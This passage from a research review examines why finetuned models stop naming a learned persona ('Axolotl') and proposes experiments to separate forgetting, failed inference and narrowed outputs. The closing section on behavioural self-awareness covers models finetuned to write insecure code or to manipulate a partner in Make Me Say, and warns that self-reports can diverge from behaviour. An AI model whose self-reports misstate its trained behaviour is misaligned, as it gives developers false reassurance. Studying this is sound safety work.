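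*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) also separates recall from use, calling a fact "active" if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall and "inert" if it doesn't. The better predictor of generalisation was how easily a linear function could extract the fact from the model's activations before finetuning. This measure still predicted generalisation after the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the subject appeared.

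To find out how models acquire the downstream components, Feng and colleagues invented a new kind of implication. They paired cities with random animals, such as Tokyo with the tiger, and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained three models on such facts and implications for 80 people, one with the facts first, one with the implications first, and one with both mixed together. All three learned the training data. The researchers then taught each model new "dax" facts about other people and tested whether it could work out the "wug" implications.

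The model trained on the implications first did much worse. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a model can only use facts it has already learned. If it has already learned to associate John Doe with Tokyo, it can learn the implication by learning to map "Tokyo" to "tiger", and this skill carries over to new people. If it sees the implication first, it can only memorise that John Doe goes with the tiger. The order effect also appeared in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models. Some generalisation remained even with the implications first, which this explanation doesn't account for.

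This kind of order effect can look like forgetting. The implications-first model was trained on the implications early, then on facts for a long time. Someone who saw only the final test might think the later stage had overwritten a skill that had in fact never formed. Testing the model before the later stage, with new facts to apply the skill to, would show whether it had ever had the skill.

The effect also complicates an obvious check on the Axolotl results, which is to train on the vowel answers first and the descriptions last, so that the vowel rounds could not damage the model's memory of the descriptions. On Feng's account, the reversed order could itself weaken the link between the descriptions and the vowel answers. If the model still failed to name Axolotl, that would not rule out forgetting in the original order.

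### Inference, association or a single direction

If the model makes a real inference in several steps, changing one premise should change the conclusion. Feng and colleagues tested this with weights. They trained a model on the "dax" facts and then on the implications, and took the change in weights from the second stage alone. They added this change to another copy that had learned different facts, in which each person went with a different city:

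W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F).

Here W_F are the weights after training on the original facts, W_F,Impl the weights after training on the implications as well, and W_F′ the weights after training on the altered facts. The average rank of the implications that followed from the altered facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, the researchers transferred the weight change from training on the implications without the facts, and the average rank was 8.38. The change transferred in the main experiment must therefore have included a way of processing facts and not just a list of answers. It also included some memorised answers, since the original implications had an average rank of 3.30.

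If training links a person directly to an animal, without using the person's city as a middle step, a later change in the city should leave the old answer in place. Huang and colleagues show that whether such links extend to new cases can depend on a seemingly minor feature of the model. They compared two versions of a small attention model, one that used a single matrix to carry information from the input to the answer and one that used the product of two matrices. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the two-matrix version gave the right implications for cases outside it. The single-matrix version learned weights of zero for those implications.

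The third explanation is simpler still. Wang and colleagues finetuned the open model Gemma 3 12B with a LoRA update on a single layer, using tasks from earlier studies, including the hidden cities and the hidden functions. They looked at what the update added to the model's activations at 40 positions, half of them in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors nearly all lay along the same line. The update was therefore doing roughly the same thing everywhere:

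h′ = h + v,

where h is the original activation and v is a fixed vector, called a steering vector. When the researchers trained such a vector directly, without LoRA, it produced out-of-context reasoning about as well as LoRA or better. For the cities and functions, they added it only where the codename appeared.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents concepts such as caution or a particular city, and that many of its abilities draw on these representations. Pushing the activations towards one of them changes all the related answers at once, which looks like a series of inferences from the outside. The vectors are hard to identify in advance. For the cities and functions, the learned vector had little in common with the difference between the activations for the real name and the codename, which was the obvious candidate. Repeated training runs also produced quite different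 vectors. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis to models finetuned on insecure code and on a game called Make Me Say.

Each explanation may be right for different tasks. A single direction seems a poor way to store three chatbots with three behaviours, because the right name depends on which behaviour the model observes. It suits the vowel rounds better, because every answer needs the same change of style. If those rounds mainly added such a direction, GPT-4o would use more vowel words whatever the question, and subtracting the direction would reduce them. The name Axolotl would not necessarily change in either case.

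Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows how a behaviour can stop depending on the description that prompted it. They trained LLaMA-7B on their chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning on movie reviews. A review earned up to 1 point for being positive and 10 points for being in German, although the prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model that had not seen the descriptions of Pangolin never found the larger reward. But after the reinforcement learning, the first model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots. The description had helped it find the behaviour, and further training strengthened it whichever chatbot the prompt named. Something similar could explain why GPT-4o's use of vowel words kept rising while it called itself Axolotl less often.

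## Narrowed outputs as a third explanation

A model can retain a fact, draw the right conclusion from it and still give a wrong answer, because later training has changed which words it tends to produce. Suppose someone finetunes a model on one-line weather reports until it answers every question with one, even when a user asks for the capital of France. The model may still connect France with Paris, but it now has almost no chance of producing the word "Paris".

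A model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If a word w had probability P(w) before finetuning, and finetuning adds b_w to its score, the new probability is

P′(w) = P(w) e^{b_w} / Σ_v P(v) e^{b_v}.

When a model learns a fact, b_w depends heavily on the question, but when its outputs narrow, b_w is much the same for every question. A favoured word can then outscore the right one even though the model's knowledge supports the right one as strongly as before. Narrowing can therefore also make the model answer wrongly when the prompt supplies the answer and the model has nothing to remember.

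### Two processes called collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described what happens when each generation of a model trains on text generated by the previous one. They call the result model collapse. Early on, the models lose the rare parts of the original distribution. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

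Outputs narrow mainly because each generation is trained on a finite sample of the previous model's answers. An answer with probability q is absent from a sample of M answers with probability (1 − q)^M. For example, an answer that a model gives 2% of the time has about a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 50. If the next model copies the sample's distribution exactly, it never gives the absent answer, and neither do its successors. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this idealised case the models eventually give only one answer.

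They also tested a real language model with 125 million weights. Finetuning on real text lowered its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) from 115 to 34, but later generations that saw only generated text lost some of this improvement. Keeping 10% of the original data made this loss minor. Even in theory, the loop does not always end badly, since *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset.

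Mode collapse, in the sense that matters for Axolotl, doesn't require such a loop. One round of finetuning on a single unusual style can make a model answer everything in that style. Imran and colleagues cite Shumailov's work when they warn that the vowel answers may cause mode collapse, but their treatment model never trained on its own answers, because other models had written the answers in all seven bins beforehand. Its outputs could still have narrowed with each round, but not because of the compounding sampling error that Shumailov and colleagues describe.

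### What the vowel rule does to a name

Unlike "Pangolin", the names "Axolotl" and "Albatross" begin with vowels. A general preference for words that begin with vowels would make these two names more likely even if the model had inferred nothing about itself. However, every word of "I am an AI assistant" also begins with a vowel, so the same preference would also favour an answer that names no persona.

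These two effects could together produce a rise and then a fall. Suppose a model has written "I am" and has four possible next words, one of which is the "an" of "an AI assistant". Early vowel training makes all the vowel-beginning words four times as likely relative to "Pangolin". Later training makes "an" a further eight times as likely, because it is a common word in the training answers, whereas the researchers kept the name "Axolotl" out of them. The probabilities are then:

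| Next word | Before | After early training | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| an | 20% | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Axolotl | 30% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Albatross | 10% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| Pangolin | 40% | 14.3% | 4.8% |

In the example, Axolotl rises and then falls below its starting level, roughly as in the experiment, without any forgetting or inference. The numbers are invented, so they show only that narrowing could produce such a curve.

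A strict ban on other words can't explain the real results. After round 4, about half the words in the treatment GPT-4o's answers to yes/no questions still began with consonants, yet it had stopped calling itself Pangolin. Its use of the name Axolotl had been declining since round 2, even though that name satisfies the rule. If narrowing caused that decline, it must have done so through a preference for particular answers, such as the generic one in the example.

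The model's descriptions of its behaviour are harder to give within the vowel rule than the name is. In "I use words that begin with vowels", five of the seven words break the rule. If the rule were suppressing answers, the descriptions should have faded well before the name. Imran and colleagues report a similar pattern for both, which suggests that the vowel rule was not the main obstacle.

### What the Albatross curve can show

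Albatross is a better comparison than Pangolin for separating a preference for initial vowels from an effect specific to Axolotl, because Albatross and Axolotl both begin with a vowel and take three tokens. In the worked example, Axolotl stays exactly three times as likely as Albatross because each change affects both names equally.

Imran and colleagues report that GPT-4o's identification with every chatbot except Axolotl dropped sharply after round 1, while its identification with Axolotl kept rising until round 2. A preference for words that begin with a vowel can't explain that difference, and neither can a general loss of everything learned from the descriptions. Unless the difference was due to chance, something specific to Axolotl must have caused it.

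That does not necessarily mean the model recognised its own behaviour as Axolotl's. The vowel answers did not fit Albatross's description, as with Pangolin, so GPT-4o may have ruled out Albatross without finding positive evidence for Axolotl. A comparison without this problem would need a persona whose name begins with a vowel and whose behaviour is compatible with the training answers.

The Albatross curve is even less useful for explaining Axolotl's later decline, because both curves would fall whether the model forgot the descriptions or drifted towards answering "I am an AI assistant". The control models can't separate these causes either, since they never learned the names.

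### When a model trains on its own answers

Imran avoided training the model on its own answers because they might have contained the name. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of training in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They asked whether a persona grows stronger when each model in a series trains on its predecessor's output.

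They gave the first model in each series one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical tone ("bliss"), hopelessness, sycophancy and misanthropy. GPT-4o mini then scored each model's answers to twelve questions from 1 to 100, for the trait and separately for coherence. If s(M) is a model's trait score, the trait counted as having grown when

s(M_j) − s(M_seed) ≥ 15 for some cycle j ≥ 4,

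where M_seed is the first model with the trait and M_j is the model after j further cycles.

The researchers used ordinary finetuning on chat answers, finetuning on free-form documents, and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Training in each cycle | Starting weights | Growth of the trait |
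|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's chat answers | Original model | Isolated cases |
| Predecessor's documents | Original model | 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO: predecessor's answers preferred to the original model's | Predecessor | Common across many settings |
| The same DPO data | Original model | Almost none |

In the first two settings, most traits persisted or decayed. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in another set of runs the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. Smaller datasets gave erratic results. The lucky trait grew when the first model trained on 24 examples of it and each later model trained on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 initial examples it had almost disappeared by cycle 6.

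Roe and colleagues repeated some of the chat runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the first model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in only 1 of 170, partly because retraining can fail to instil the trait. For hopelessness, the trait threshold that the first model reached rose from 5% to 40% when the number of initial examples went from 14 to 16, so a retrained model could easily start with almost none of the trait to amplify.

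Each Axolotl round continued from the last checkpoint, whereas most of these runs restarted from the original model. But chaining the checkpoints made little difference in ordinary finetuning. With the first model kept, hopelessness grew again in 16 of 30 chained runs and 20 of 30 restarted ones. A chained version of the document training produced no significant growth.

Preference training was the exception. Each DPO round pushes the model towards its predecessor and away from the original, so changes can accumulate if the next round starts from the newly trained model. When rounds were chained this way, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Restarting from the original model removed nearly all the growth.

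### A stronger persona or a broken model

In ordinary finetuning, models usually became less coherent as a trait grew stronger. One model with the luck trait received nearly the maximum trait score for answers that consisted mostly of emojis associated with luck. Models with the hopelessness trait repeated phrases such as "I'm sorry". Sycophantic models stayed superficially fluent, but their answers turned into repetitive praise.

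The Axolotl score has the same weakness, because the answer "a a a a a" would get a perfect score. A rising share of words that begin with a vowel therefore doesn't show on its own that GPT-4o was adopting a persona, since its answers may just have been getting more repetitive.

To measure variety in the DPO runs, Roe and colleagues used the branching factor, which is approximately

B = exp[−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)]

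for an answer of T tokens, averaged over several sampled answers. If the model always has four equally likely next tokens, B is 4. In the chained lucky runs where the trait grew, B rose at first along with the trait, so those models were expressing the persona in more varied ways. In the three runs with a severe loss of coherence, B fell sharply after cycle 2 or 3. Even in the more coherent DPO runs, though, sentences tended to become much shorter.

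These experiments used small datasets and models from only two families, and they measured behaviour without asking the models to name a persona. They still show that a trait can grow with or without narrowing. In the Axolotl experiment, the growth had a more direct cause, since each new set of answers contained more words that began with vowels than the previous set did.

### Traces of narrow training

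Narrow finetuning can also change what happens inside a model when it reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after finetuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in the activations of a middle layer:

δ_j = average of (h_finetuned,j − h_original,j).

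They converted these differences into related words and also added the differences to the model's activations while it wrote. One model had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers, and its differences yielded words such as "cat" and "kitty". Across 33 finetuned models, an AI agent that had this information and could ask five questions identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without this information succeeded in 39% of cases, even though it could ask 50 questions.

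Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting to something that all the training examples shared. To test this, they replaced the activations along δ_j in models trained on false facts with those of the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their finetuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, while the third became worse at that too, though by less. In the first two, the change that finetuning made along δ_j had improved predictions on the finetuning data and worsened them on ordinary text, as one would expect if finetuning shifted the activations in the same way regardless of the text.

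The traces remained readable when the researchers compared the finetuned model with a version from before its chat training. The agent did about equally well, although the difference now included all of that training. Minder and colleagues see a similarity to catastrophic forgetting, but a recent narrow change can dominate the average difference without erasing the earlier training.

Mixing in other text weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline with 4,000 added texts.

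For models trained on harmful advice, adding ordinary chat data reduced the traces but did not remove them, and the harmful behaviour persisted. Narrowness can therefore be reduced, at least in part, without removing the learned behaviour. Adding ordinary conversations to the vowel rounds might let GPT-4o learn the style with less effect on its other answers. If it then kept calling itself Axolotl, the cause would still be uncertain, because mixed data can also keep a model from forgetting earlier facts.

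## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

To find out why a model has stopped giving a persona's name, researchers need to measure each step between the stored fact and the name, and they need to do so at the same checkpoints. Storage and access count as one step here (R), because a wrong answer to a recall question can come from the loss of either. The other two steps are the inference that the description applies to the model itself (I) and the expression of the name (E):

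P(correct name) = P(R) × P(I given R) × P(E given R and I).

### Three ways to arrive at 10%

In an invented example, a model names its persona 40% of the time before later finetuning and 10% afterwards.

| Case | Fact reachable | Inference made | Name expressed | Correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later finetuning | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Afterwards, with lost facts | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
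| Afterwards, with failed inference | 80% | 12.5% | 100% | 10% |
| Afterwards, with narrowed outputs | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

A recall test on many personas can distinguish lost facts from failed inference even when the final naming rate is the same. Suppose researchers invent 40 personas and finetune a separate copy of the model to behave like each one. In this example, if the facts are lost, 8 copies recall their persona's description and 4 of those give the right name. If inference has failed, 32 copies recall the description and again 4 of those give the right name. The final rate is 10% in both cases, but among copies that recall the description, the share giving the right name is 50% with lost facts and 12.5% with failed inference.

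This comparison requires a group of remembered personas and a group of forgotten ones, so it can't be made with Axolotl alone. With only one persona, any oddity of the name or the behaviour also affects the whole result. Even forty personas are barely enough, since the 95% confidence intervals in the example, about 22% to 78% and about 5% to 28%, overlap slightly.

Several steps may weaken at once. On a logarithmic scale, their contributions add up:

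log(P_after / P_before) = change in log P(R) + change in log P(I given R) + change in log P(E given R and I).

If recall falls from 80% to 40% and inference from 50% to 25%, the naming rate drops from 40% to 10%, and each step accounts for half of the decline.

But the steps may not be independent. O'Neill and colleagues compared fifteen combinations of training data and method. Where models were worse at using a new fact than at stating it, they also tended to retain less after twenty facts (rank correlation −0.68, 95% interval −0.88 to −0.29). A poorly learned fact may be both hard to use and easy to lose, so researchers should measure all three steps before the later finetuning as well as after it.

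### Testing whether the fact is still within reach

The simplest test is to ask about the persona in the third person after every round. One question goes from name to behaviour ("What does the Axolotl chatbot do?") and another from behaviour to name ("Which chatbot answers in words that begin with vowels?"). Both are needed because of the reversal curse. If a model answers both correctly but no longer calls itself Axolotl, it has not lost the description.

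A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a small change of wording can change the result. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of invented countries. One copy was trained on the facts written only as statements, while the other was also trained on the same facts written as questions, dialogues, commands and entries such as "Capital of A: B". Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

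Afterwards, both copies correctly completed "The capital of X is" more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements never gave the right capital, while the other gave it 97.7% of the time. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts made no difference. A researcher who used only the second prompt would have concluded that this copy had not learned the capitals.

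Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found no significant difference between two ways of phrasing the questions. But a Wikipedia fact has probably appeared in many more contexts in a model's training data than the description of Axolotl, so it still seems advisable to test each fact with several wordings.

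Calderon and colleagues' method can also separate storage from access in closed models like GPT-4o, since it uses only the models' answers. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in response to at least one prompt that closely resembles the original text. They count it as known only if the model correctly answers four questions about it, two in each direction, more than half the time over eight attempts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without written reasoning, failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

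For Axolotl, the encoding prompt could be a training description cut off just before the name. A model that completes the description but fails the ordinary questions has lost access. If the model can't complete the description either, erasure becomes more likely, though another prompt might still have worked.

Multiple-choice questions also help tell the explanations apart. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on open questions in the reverse direction than in the forward direction, but none did clearly worse in reverse when the questions were multiple choice. A model can therefore recognise a name that it fails to produce. With only three chatbots to choose from, a guess is right a third of the time, so the test needs more names that the model has learned equally well.

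Letting a model reason in writing is another possible test of access. Written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known in models designed to reason this way, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. In the Axolotl case, however, written reasoning would also help with the inference, so if the model then gave the name, the result would not show whether access or inference had failed before.

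### Looking for facts that questions miss

If a model fails all the recall questions, researchers can test whether it relearns the description faster than it learns a new persona. Much faster relearning suggests that part of the old description survived, though perhaps only the name.

Retraining gives stronger evidence when it can't supply the answers being tested. Zheng and colleagues retrained on other forgotten questions, and *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) used data even less related to the test. Models that had trained on repeated solutions did badly at mathematics after a further stage of finetuning, but their mathematical ability returned after brief training on chat responses from non-mathematical sources.

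Researchers could try the same after the seventh vowel round, with about fifty ordinary conversations that mention no chatbot. If the model then called itself Axolotl more often than a control model did, the link must have remained in the weights. But this test can't show whether the conversations restored access to the description or only widened the range of answers.

With an open model, researchers can also compare log-probabilities by checking whether "Axolotl" is more probable than the other personas' names after a prompt that describes the vowel rule. Comparing it with all possible words could miss a surviving fact. In Palit and colleagues' simplified model, the correct answer for most old facts still ranked first within the half of the vocabulary that contained it, even when recall was at its lowest. Comparing the names can't show that the model is able to use a preference for "Axolotl",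 and differences in how likely the names were from the start can distort the result.

Probes need similar care. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked that their probes dropped to 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, when they shuffled the labels or probed a model that had not been finetuned. Accuracy also fell to 50% when the model had trained on all the stages mixed together from the start. A probe for the vowel rule should pass comparable checks and work on personas left out of its training data. Even if it does, the model may not use the information the probe detects.

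Changing a hidden state can show more than reading it. Jang and colleagues replaced the state just before the answer in "- Capital of X:" with the corresponding state from the successful prompt, "The capital of X is". The statement-only copy's accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%, while a random state of the same size didn't raise it. States from prompts about another country's capital raised accuracy to 95.1%, and states from prompts about currencies raised it to 94.6%. The transferred states therefore can't have supplied the right capital, which must have come from the weights.

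Jang's model had never been able to answer the failing prompt, so this was not a recovery from forgetting. But because the states work across facts, a researcher could take one from a question about a persona the model still remembers and use it in a question about Axolotl. If the model then answered correctly, that would be strong evidence that it had lost access to the description. If it still failed, the description might have been erased, or the model might have lost access to it for another reason.

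### Testing the inference

Imran and colleagues treat "What is your name?" as equivalent to asking which chatbot produced the observed answers. The two questions are equivalent only for a model that uses its own answers as evidence about its identity. Researchers can separate them by showing the model a text made up of vowel words and asking which chatbot wrote it.

If a model answers "Axolotl" when shown an example of the behaviour, but not when asked for its own name, it can get from the behaviour to the name and fails only to apply the result to itself. If it passes the recall questions but can't name Axolotl from the example, it can't connect the example to the description. A correct answer could still come from association instead of reasoning.

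The comparison is also uneven, because the text puts the behaviour in the prompt. After the vowel rounds, a model asked only "What is your name?" has to know how it behaves without seeing an example. Researchers could reduce this difference by having the model answer ten ordinary questions before asking its name, so that its own vowel words are in the prompt.

Another test is to put the descriptions of all the chatbots back in the prompt and ask the model which one it is. The prompt shouldn't say "You are Axolotl", because that would give away the answer. The control models, which never learned the descriptions, serve as the baseline.

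If the name returns when the description is in the prompt, the narrowed outputs can't have been blocking it completely. But the prompt supplies the facts, so the model doesn't need to have stored them or be able to retrieve them, and the result fits erasure as well as loss of access. It also fits failed inference, because the inference is easier with the facts in the prompt. It is more informative if the name stays missing, which suggests that the model either doesn't apply the description to itself or can't express the name it infers.

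Practice may also repair the inference. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), models trained on an artificial dataset could recall facts about individual subjects, but failed when they had to infer from a few examples which kind of attribute the prompt required. After finetuning on different sequences that also required an implicit inference and used only some of the subjects, the models could do the task for the others.

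For chatbots, researchers could train a model to identify some personas from their behaviour and then test it on the remaining ones. Success would show that the weights still held the remaining personas' descriptions. It would not prove that the model had previously lacked the inference, because practice can also improve access to stored descriptions. Jang and colleagues found that earlier practice with currency facts raised average retrieval of new capitals in two unfamiliar forms from 1.2% to 94.4%.

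### Testing whether the later rounds did the damage

To find out what the vowel rounds changed, researchers need models that went through different later training.

One such model could train for seven rounds on ordinary answers to the same kind of questions, with the same number of updates and similar answer lengths. It would not behave like Axolotl, so asking for its name would have no correct answer, but researchers could compare its recall of all the descriptions with the vowel-trained model's. They could also check whether it still calls itself Pangolin after German examples. If recall fell as much in both models, further finetuning in general would be enough to explain the forgetting.

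If its recall held up, the vowel answers might have caused the forgetting or might only have narrowed the outputs. One comparison dataset can't show how general the damage is, because Chen and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting varied greatly with the second dataset. Palit and colleagues found that the shape of the curve changed too. When the answers to the new facts came from the same pools as both sets of old answers, recall of both sets declined slowly instead of collapsing and recovering.

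The same number of updates may also change a model more in one run than in another. Researchers could match the runs by the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used, which measures how much the model's answers have shifted.

Joint training mixes the descriptions and the vowel answers in random order, so no later stage can overwrite an earlier one. If the model recalls Axolotl's description but still doesn't give the name, failed inference becomes the most likely explanation. If it does give the name, either forgetting or narrowing could have caused the failure in the original order, because mixing the data counteracts both. Training on the descriptions last is less informative, because experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that this order may itself weaken the inference.

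Replaying some descriptions between the vowel rounds has similar limits, because it refreshes the facts, keeps the answers varied, and may also make the model more likely to mention a chatbot's name for any reason. With many personas, researchers can replay the descriptions of some and test the others. If the model still produces the names of the others too, replay has done more than reteach the replayed facts.

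### Separating the name from the description

Swapping the names tests whether the model chooses "Axolotl" because of its description or because of some property of the word. One model learns the original descriptions, and another learns them with the names swapped, so that Pangolin answers in vowel words and Axolotl answers in German. Both models then go through the vowel rounds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first model calls itself Axolotl 30% of the time and the second 22%. Then only 8 points depend on what the descriptions said about Axolotl. The other 22 reflect a preference for the name, perhaps because it starts with a vowel. All four explanations allow a small difference, so we can't tell from it why the descriptions had so little influence.

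Researchers can also look for narrowed outputs in the wrong answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, in models finetuned to reason in Greek, some losses that looked like forgetting disappeared under better controls. Models trained in two phases failed to produce the requested answer line in 33–40% of cases, compared with 12% after a single phase. The models also kept their common-sense ability but expressed it differently in long answers.

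For the name questions, it would help to count separately the answers that name the right persona, those that name another persona, those that name a generic assistant, and those that are unusable. If generic answers replace all the persona names in equal proportion, narrowing is a good explanation. But a general loss of access to the descriptions could produce the same pattern, so the recall questions are still necessary.

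### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that only one thing has gone wrong. "Name" means the right name when the model is asked about itself.

| Test | Erasure | Loss of access | Failed inference | Narrowed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person recall, both directions | Fails in every form | Fails in some or all open forms, but a close match to the training text may work | Passes | Open answers may fail, multiple choice passes |
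| Relearning the description | As slow as for a new persona | Much faster | Little to relearn | Little to relearn |
| Brief training on ordinary conversations | Name stays missing | Name may return | Name stays missing | Name returns |
| Log-probabilities and probes | No trace of the behaviour | Trace remains | Trace remains | Trace remains |
| Hidden state from a successful question | Recall stays lost | Recall returns | Recall was already intact | Recall was already intact |
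| "Which chatbot wrote this text?" | Fails | Usually fails | Fails, unless only self-identification is at fault | Passes if the name fits the style |
| Descriptions in the prompt | Name returns | Name returns | Name returns, unless the model can't apply them to itself | Name stays missing |
| Unrelated training of equal length | Recall falls if the damage is general | Recall falls if the damage is general | Recall holds | Recall holds |
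| Joint training | Name appears | Name appears | Name stays missing | Name partly returns |
| Replay of the persona's descriptions | Name survives | Name survives | Name stays missing | Name partly survives |
| Swapped names | Name stops following the description | Name stops following the description | Name never follows the description | The same name is favoured in both versions |

Researchers have already run many of these tests, but on different models and for different purposes. O'Neill and colleagues come closest to combining them. They measured recall, use and log-probabilities in the same repeatedly finetuned models, and also put the facts back in the prompt. But their questions named the subject, so the models never had to infer a name from behaviour. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* tests recall and inference in the same models but does not follow them through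 repeated finetuning on other material.

Chen and colleagues tested replay and a range of later datasets, Zheng and colleagues tested relearning, and Feng and colleagues compared training orders. None of them asked a model to identify itself. Imran and colleagues asked after every round, but they do not report third-person recall. No published study appears to have measured recall, persona inference and self-naming at the same checkpoints, or combined swapped names with repeated finetuning on a persona's behaviour.

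### A design for a new Axolotl experiment

A rerun should use an open model, so that researchers can examine its probabilities and hidden states. The rerun also needs forty personas whose behaviours vary by degree, such as the share of words that begin with vowels, of words that are very short, or of sentences that are questions. The personas' names should all have the same number of tokens, and half should begin with a vowel.

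The inference might be too hard if one model learns all forty personas, so the researchers could divide them into five sets of eight. For each set, they would train three copies of the model with different random seeds, using 300 descriptions per persona. From each copy, they would train a separate branch for each persona in the set, using seven rounds of fifty demonstrations as in the original experiment. That makes 40 × 3 = 120 branches in each of the first four conditions below.

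| Condition | Descriptions learned first | Seven later rounds | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | The persona's own set | Demonstrations of the persona | 120 |
| Swapped names | The same set with names exchanged | The same demonstrations | 120 |
| Control | A different set | The same demonstrations | 120 |
| Replay | The persona's own set | The same demonstrations, plus ten descriptions per round from four of the eight personas | 120 |
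| Ordinary answers | Each set in turn | Ordinary answers of the same length | 15 |

In this design, unlike in Imran's, the control models receive as many updates on descriptions as the treatment models. In the replay condition, the researchers choose the four personas so that half of the branches receive descriptions of their own persona.

The researchers test every branch before the first round and after each of the seven:

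- 100 questions about the model's own name, asked without examples.
- Four recall questions about each of the eight personas, two in each direction, with eight answers to each question.
- 100 texts for which the model has to say which chatbot wrote them.
- 100 questions about its own name with all eight descriptions in the prompt.
- A comparison of the log-probabilities of the eight names after each description.

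After the last round, they also train a copy of each main branch on fifty ordinary conversations and repeat the tests.

The number of personas matters more than the number of questions, because the aim is to generalise beyond Axolotl. For a paired comparison between two conditions, the smallest average difference that n personas can detect with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

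d = 2.8 × SD / √n,

where SD is the standard deviation of the difference across personas. If it is 25 percentage points, which is only a guess, forty personas can detect a difference of about 11 points. The three branches for each persona should be averaged first, since they are not independent evidence about new personas.

If the later rounds erase the descriptions, every form of recall should fall, while the naming rate among the personas still recalled should stay about the same. Accuracy on the log-probability test should approach one in eight, or 12.5%. Neither the ordinary conversations nor the replay of other personas should bring back the missing names.

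Loss of access should also lower recall on open questions, but accuracy on the log-probability test should stay well above 12.5%. The model should recall some names again after the ordinary conversations, and putting descriptions in the prompt should restore many of them at once.

If failed inference is the explanation, recall should stay high while the naming rate among recalled personas is low. If that rate is already low before the first round, the later finetuning didn't cause the failure. If it starts high and falls, the demonstrations have weakened the inference, and the authorship questions can test whether the model still infers the name from behaviour in text it didn't write.

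If the model's outputs have narrowed, it should give more generic answers in the main condition than after ordinary rounds, but the log-probability test results should change little. Putting the descriptions in the prompt should help much less than it would if the problem were lost access, while the ordinary conversations should help a great deal.

The researchers should first run a small pilot to check that the starting models can recall most of the descriptions and can pick the right persona from examples more often than chance. If the models fail either test, there is no ability for the later rounds to damage, and the researchers would need a more capable model or more varied descriptions before they could learn anything from the full experiment.

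## What models report about their behaviour after several rounds of finetuning

In the later Axolotl rounds, GPT-4o became less likely to describe the vowel rule, even though it had been trained on descriptions of it. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao et al., 2025) showed that other models can correctly describe a behaviour that no training text described, an ability called behavioural self-awareness. If such reports stayed accurate through further finetuning, developers could use them to check how a model has changed. But a later round might change the report more than the behaviour, and the report would then be falsely reassuring.

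### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

Betley's group studied three trained behaviours: preferring risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get its partner to say a secret word. In the first case, described earlier, models that had learned to prefer risks such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one later called themselves risk-seeking.

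*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeats all three settings on open models, with a very small LoRA update to a single layer. The risk-trained model was asked, among other things, whether it preferred risk or safety and how it thought it had been finetuned to choose between lotteries. All of its answers counted as self-aware, compared with 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words in the game.

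Steering vectors produced similar scores, and each vector was specific to its subject. The insecure-code vectors produced self-aware answers about risk only 10–11% of the time, and the risk vectors produced self-aware answers about code 18–22% of the time. Finetuning therefore hadn't just made the models more likely to give self-aware answers on any subject.

A vector that pushes a model towards the idea of risk might lead it to call itself risk-seeking and to say the same of its user or of AI systems in general. To show that a report concerns the model's own policy, researchers need to ask the same question about other characters and get different answers.

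### One round to make a model harmful, another to undo it

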